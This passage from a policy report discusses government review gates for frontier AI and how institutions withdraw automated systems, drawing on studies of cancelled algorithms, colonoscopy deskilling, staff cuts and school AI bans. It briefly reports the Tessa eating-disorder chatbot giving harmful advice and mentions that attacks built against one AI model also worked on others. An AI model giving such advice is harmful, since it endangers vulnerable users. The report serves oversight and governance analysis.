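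If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have no power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development; otherwise, companies may have to justify many ordinary experiments to a regulator. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### Objections to a government gate

Many critics of the American framework object to its secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Officials have a reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But officials could publish the threshold, the timetable and the consequences of a bad result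 without revealing the questions.

Secrecy also favours large companies. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that only a few firms will know the standards, and Semafor reports concern that firms left out of the briefings will not volunteer for review. It may be true, as defenders can reply, that few small companies can train a model powerful enough to qualify, but a start-up cannot check this while the threshold is secret.

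Political control is a more serious worry. Three months before it recalled Fable 5, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. In late June an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company "has worked positively with the government", and the controls ended days later. Nobody has shown that officials were punishing or rewarding Anthropic, but a company in its position would have good reason not to offend them.

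Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical grounds. A company could then challenge a decision by showing that the grounds were wrong. Adam Thierer, who generally opposes gates, also dislikes informal ones. He told Fortune that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

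Reviews also take time. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a 30-day wait for each would have totaled about three months. Much of that time could overlap with the developer's own checks, and trusted partners could keep using the model in the meantime, as Glasswing's members did with Mythos. The government could also reserve the full 30 days for models clearly more capable than the last one it tested, and review small updates in a few days.

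## How often AI systems are withdrawn and what makes withdrawal hard

Much is known about Robodebt, MiDAS and the Pentagon's use of Claude because all three ended in public. Three famous cases cannot show how often institutions withdraw automated systems, but two studies have each collected dozens of cases.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 cases in which authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned an automated decision system. In 2020 the researchers asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They studied 12 cases in depth, including Robodebt and MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people.

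Agencies dropped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot or test, and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans, many on facial recognition, that came before any known use.

| Reason for the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
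| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The reasons overlap, averaging about 2.4 per case. "Legal action" covers lawsuits and nine city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it).

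The top line of the table somewhat supports deploying first, because in half the cases officials acted at least partly because they doubted that the system worked. But they often had to be pressured to act. Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical press coverage.

### How organisations come to abandon an algorithm

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) followed 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn, from hiring software to chatbots. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. Campaigns typically began when people discovered that a system existed or was doing harm. They gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the system's owner until the owner decided what to do. The last phase, which the researchers call death, covers what happens after a system is abandoned. Campaigns could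 skip phases or return to earlier ones.

Just finding out about a system could take a long time. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it. The state decided within two weeks to stop using the tool.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Withdrawal took much longer, often years, when a court or regulator had to force it. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that agencies used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than systems that other work depended on.

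Few owners reviewed the decisions a system had already made. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers had reconsidered rejected CVs or that officials had reopened closed child welfare cases. British exam boards were an exception, replacing the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

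A system can also stay in use elsewhere after one agency withdraws it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, its maker changed the company's name to Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

### Why these studies give no rate of withdrawal

The 60 per cent abandonment rate in Johnson and colleagues' sample is not a reliable estimate of how often organisations abandon harmful systems, because the researchers looked for systems that somebody had already campaigned against and chose those with good public records. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so PredPol is among the 24 abandoned systems. Redden and colleagues included only cancellations and say their list may be incomplete.

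A count of withdrawn AI systems doesn't show how often governments withdraw harmful ones, because it leaves out failing systems that stay in use without attracting attention. Suppose a researcher finds 30 withdrawn systems in one country. The government withdrew three-quarters of the harmful systems if there were 40, but only one in 20 if there were 600.

Quiet withdrawals are missing too. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions that an endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI polyp detector for three months and did not keep it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the AI and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody had protested or sued, so a search for scandals would probably miss this case. Institutions may therefore give up AI more readily than the two studies suggest, at least when a tool simply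 doesn't help.

The same bias affects the reasons given for withdrawal. Researchers who search news reports will find the systems that reporters wrote about, so press coverage may seem a more important cause than it is. They will also miss many pilots that ended without publicity.

Estimating how often AI systems are withdrawn requires a list of systems made before anyone knows which will fail. The US federal AI inventory and the FDA's list of authorised AI devices partly meet this requirement. Veterans Affairs withdrew about 4 per cent of its deployed high-impact uses, and companies recalled or corrected about 6 per cent of the devices, but neither figure measures how many of the rest should have been withdrawn.

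### Whether doctors lose the skill

People can go back to the old process only if they still know how to do the work. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the margin of error for the fall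 runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Other things changed over those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their autumn rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

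A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas.

| Examinations with a finding | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
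|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, on days it was off | 22.4% | | |
| After AI was removed | | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after the AI was withdrawn as they had before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after withdrawal were 0.93 times the odds before introduction, and the data are compatible with values from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were relying on the AI while it was still part of their weekly work, and that the effect wears off once the AI is withdrawn. If so, a day's outage is a greater risk to a hospital than permanent withdrawal.

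The trial has weaknesses of its own. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also ran for more than three years, long enough that beginners' improvement with practice could have hidden a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. The two colonoscopy studies also leave out doctors who learn with AI from the first day, the group that may matter most in the long run. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctor had done at least 100 examinations before the trial. Doctors who start with AI may never learn to work without it, and a hospital that depended on them could not return to unaided examinations if it withdrew the system.

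### Staff who would have to take the work back

Agencies also lose skills when the people who have them leave. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

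Rojas was speaking for one department and mainly about networks and IT tools, where a mistake is less likely to deprive someone of a benefit. He also set conditions, including minimal privileges for each AI agent, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans involved. But other offices could run into the problem that Rojas's remark describes. The employees who check an AI system's work are often the ones who could do that work if it failed, so cutting them both weakens the monitoring and makes the system harder to withdraw.

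Even small time savings can make an AI system hard to withdraw. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. For 1,000 users, that equals 50 full-time jobs. If managers leave 50 posts empty, they cannot withdraw the chatbot without falling behind or hiring. If they use the time to clear a backlog instead, they can withdraw it at any time and lose only the extra output.

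Johnson and colleagues describe how states had to quickly develop a new process, which included training human assessors, after courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much care disabled people received. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association could easily take Tessa offline, but that did not bring back the helpline staff.

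### Political reasons to keep a system

A government may also inherit a system that an earlier government built. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this case and contains no data.

In the model, officials make AI acceptable for public decisions by surrounding it with fixed criteria, records and checks. These help expose open lawbreaking, but insiders can also learn from them exactly what gets approved, so a later leader who wants to abuse power can keep rewording a plan until it passes. In an older bureaucracy, the same leader would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press.

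The chance that such a leader succeeds is 1 − e^−(μ + ηxs), where x is the share of government work that runs through the AI process, s is how standardised that process is, η is how easily insiders can exploit it, and μ is the risk without the AI process. With invented values of 0.1 for μ and 1 for η, the chance is about 18 per cent if AI handles a fifth of the work and s is 0.5. If a budget crisis raises x to 0.8 and s to 0.9, the chance rises to 56 per cent.

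After the crisis, a well-meaning government will want to reduce the risk, but each further repair costs more and achieves less. It might stop once s is down to 0.6, which leaves the chance at 44 per cent. Peterson therefore predicts that governments will only partly roll back a temporary expansion of AI, especially where the system is large.

Part of that prediction is built into the assumptions, because the model treats the amount of AI in use as fixed during the repair. Michigan's withdrawal from MiDAS was partial, as the model predicts, but Australia closed Robodebt completely. Neither case tests the model, because both systems followed fixed rules and the model is about AI whose outputs are uncertain. A proper test would compare many agencies' use of AI before, during and after a budget crisis.

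### School bans on generative AI

Schools have reversed course on AI more than once. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release. New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. The bans did not last, and New York lifted its own within months.

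New York and Los Angeles both brought in new restrictions on 2 September 2026. New York announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for children up to eighth grade (usually aged 13 or 14). Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that this affects around 600,000 students, roughly two-thirds of the district. High school students may still use AI for specific purposes, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Los Angeles went further and barred all students from using generative AI on school-issued devices for the school year, according to States Newsroom's *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (2026).

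The districts could do this quickly because they still had teachers who knew how to run a class without AI. In Los Angeles, the change did not require a vote. Education Week (2026) reported that two school board members were surprised to learn of it, and that one of them, Nick Melvoin, was uneasy because it "didn't really come from the board". Administrators who can impose a restriction this easily can probably lift it just as easily.

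It is less clear that the districts were acting on what they had learned from using AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools, and Axios describes the research on AI's educational value as mixed. The bans are good evidence that a large institution can stop using AI when little depends on it, but weaker evidence that it will stop because of results it has measured.

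Withdrawing an AI system may also end only its official use. A student in Los Angeles who cannot open a chatbot on a school laptop can still open one on a phone. The ban is hard to enforce even on school equipment, because companies are building AI into many of the digital tools that students already use, and Klein calls a ban technically very difficult. The ban will affect students who have only a school laptop more than those with a computer at home.

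New York has promised to assess the effect of its policy, according to Education Week. If it looks only at activity on school devices, it will find that AI use has fallen sharply, even if students still use AI at home. It would need to ask students about their use at home and compare their work with that of similar students elsewhere.

### Making withdrawal cheaper

New York's moratorium has an expiry date, so officials must decide again next year whether to keep it. An expiry date on an AI system would similarly end its use unless someone chose to renew it. Stanford's three-month trial shows that this can work, since the unit measured the results and stopped using the AI. Microsoft's free security upgrades for federal agencies also had an end date, but by then many agencies were locked in and began to pay. An expiry date is therefore useful only if the organisation still has another way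 to do the work when that date arrives.

Exit clauses address an even smaller part of the problem. Suppose the benefits office would have to pay its vendor $50,000 to leave early and spend $300,000 on rebuilding and retraining. A clause that removed the fee would cut the total by only a seventh. The clause is still useful because it settles who has the authority to stop. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets either side leave at any time, but neither had done so by August 2026, so it is not yet evidence that leaving would be easy.

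With a second supplier, an organisation can replace a model that becomes too expensive or falls behind. Having one ready might not have shortened the Pentagon's exit from Claude by much, because staff would still have had to rebuild their tools. A second supplier is less helpful when both models share a fault, and Peterson cites research in which attacks designed for one AI model also worked on models from other developers. A second supplier also doesn't help an institution that wants to stop using AI altogether.

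That requires somebody to maintain the manual process. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a fallback. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends that clinicians regularly practise with the AI off. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither source includes a test of them. In the Polish study, doctors did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI after the system arrived, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection rate still appeared to fall. If that decline was real, practice alone may not be enough, and doctors may also need feedback on what they miss.

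Manual work can also show whether the tool is getting worse, which may justify the time it takes. Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 applications a month and its caseworkers screen a random 200 without seeing the tool's flags. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. This keeps several people in practice and lets the office compare their decisions with the tool's.

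Announcing a system before using it makes it even easier to drop. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, and Johnson and colleagues found that owners who gave early notice sometimes dropped a system before it could harm anyone. Missouri published its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then completed the algorithm's assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how it would affect them. The old process was still running, so the state would not have had to rehire anyone if it dropped the algorithm.
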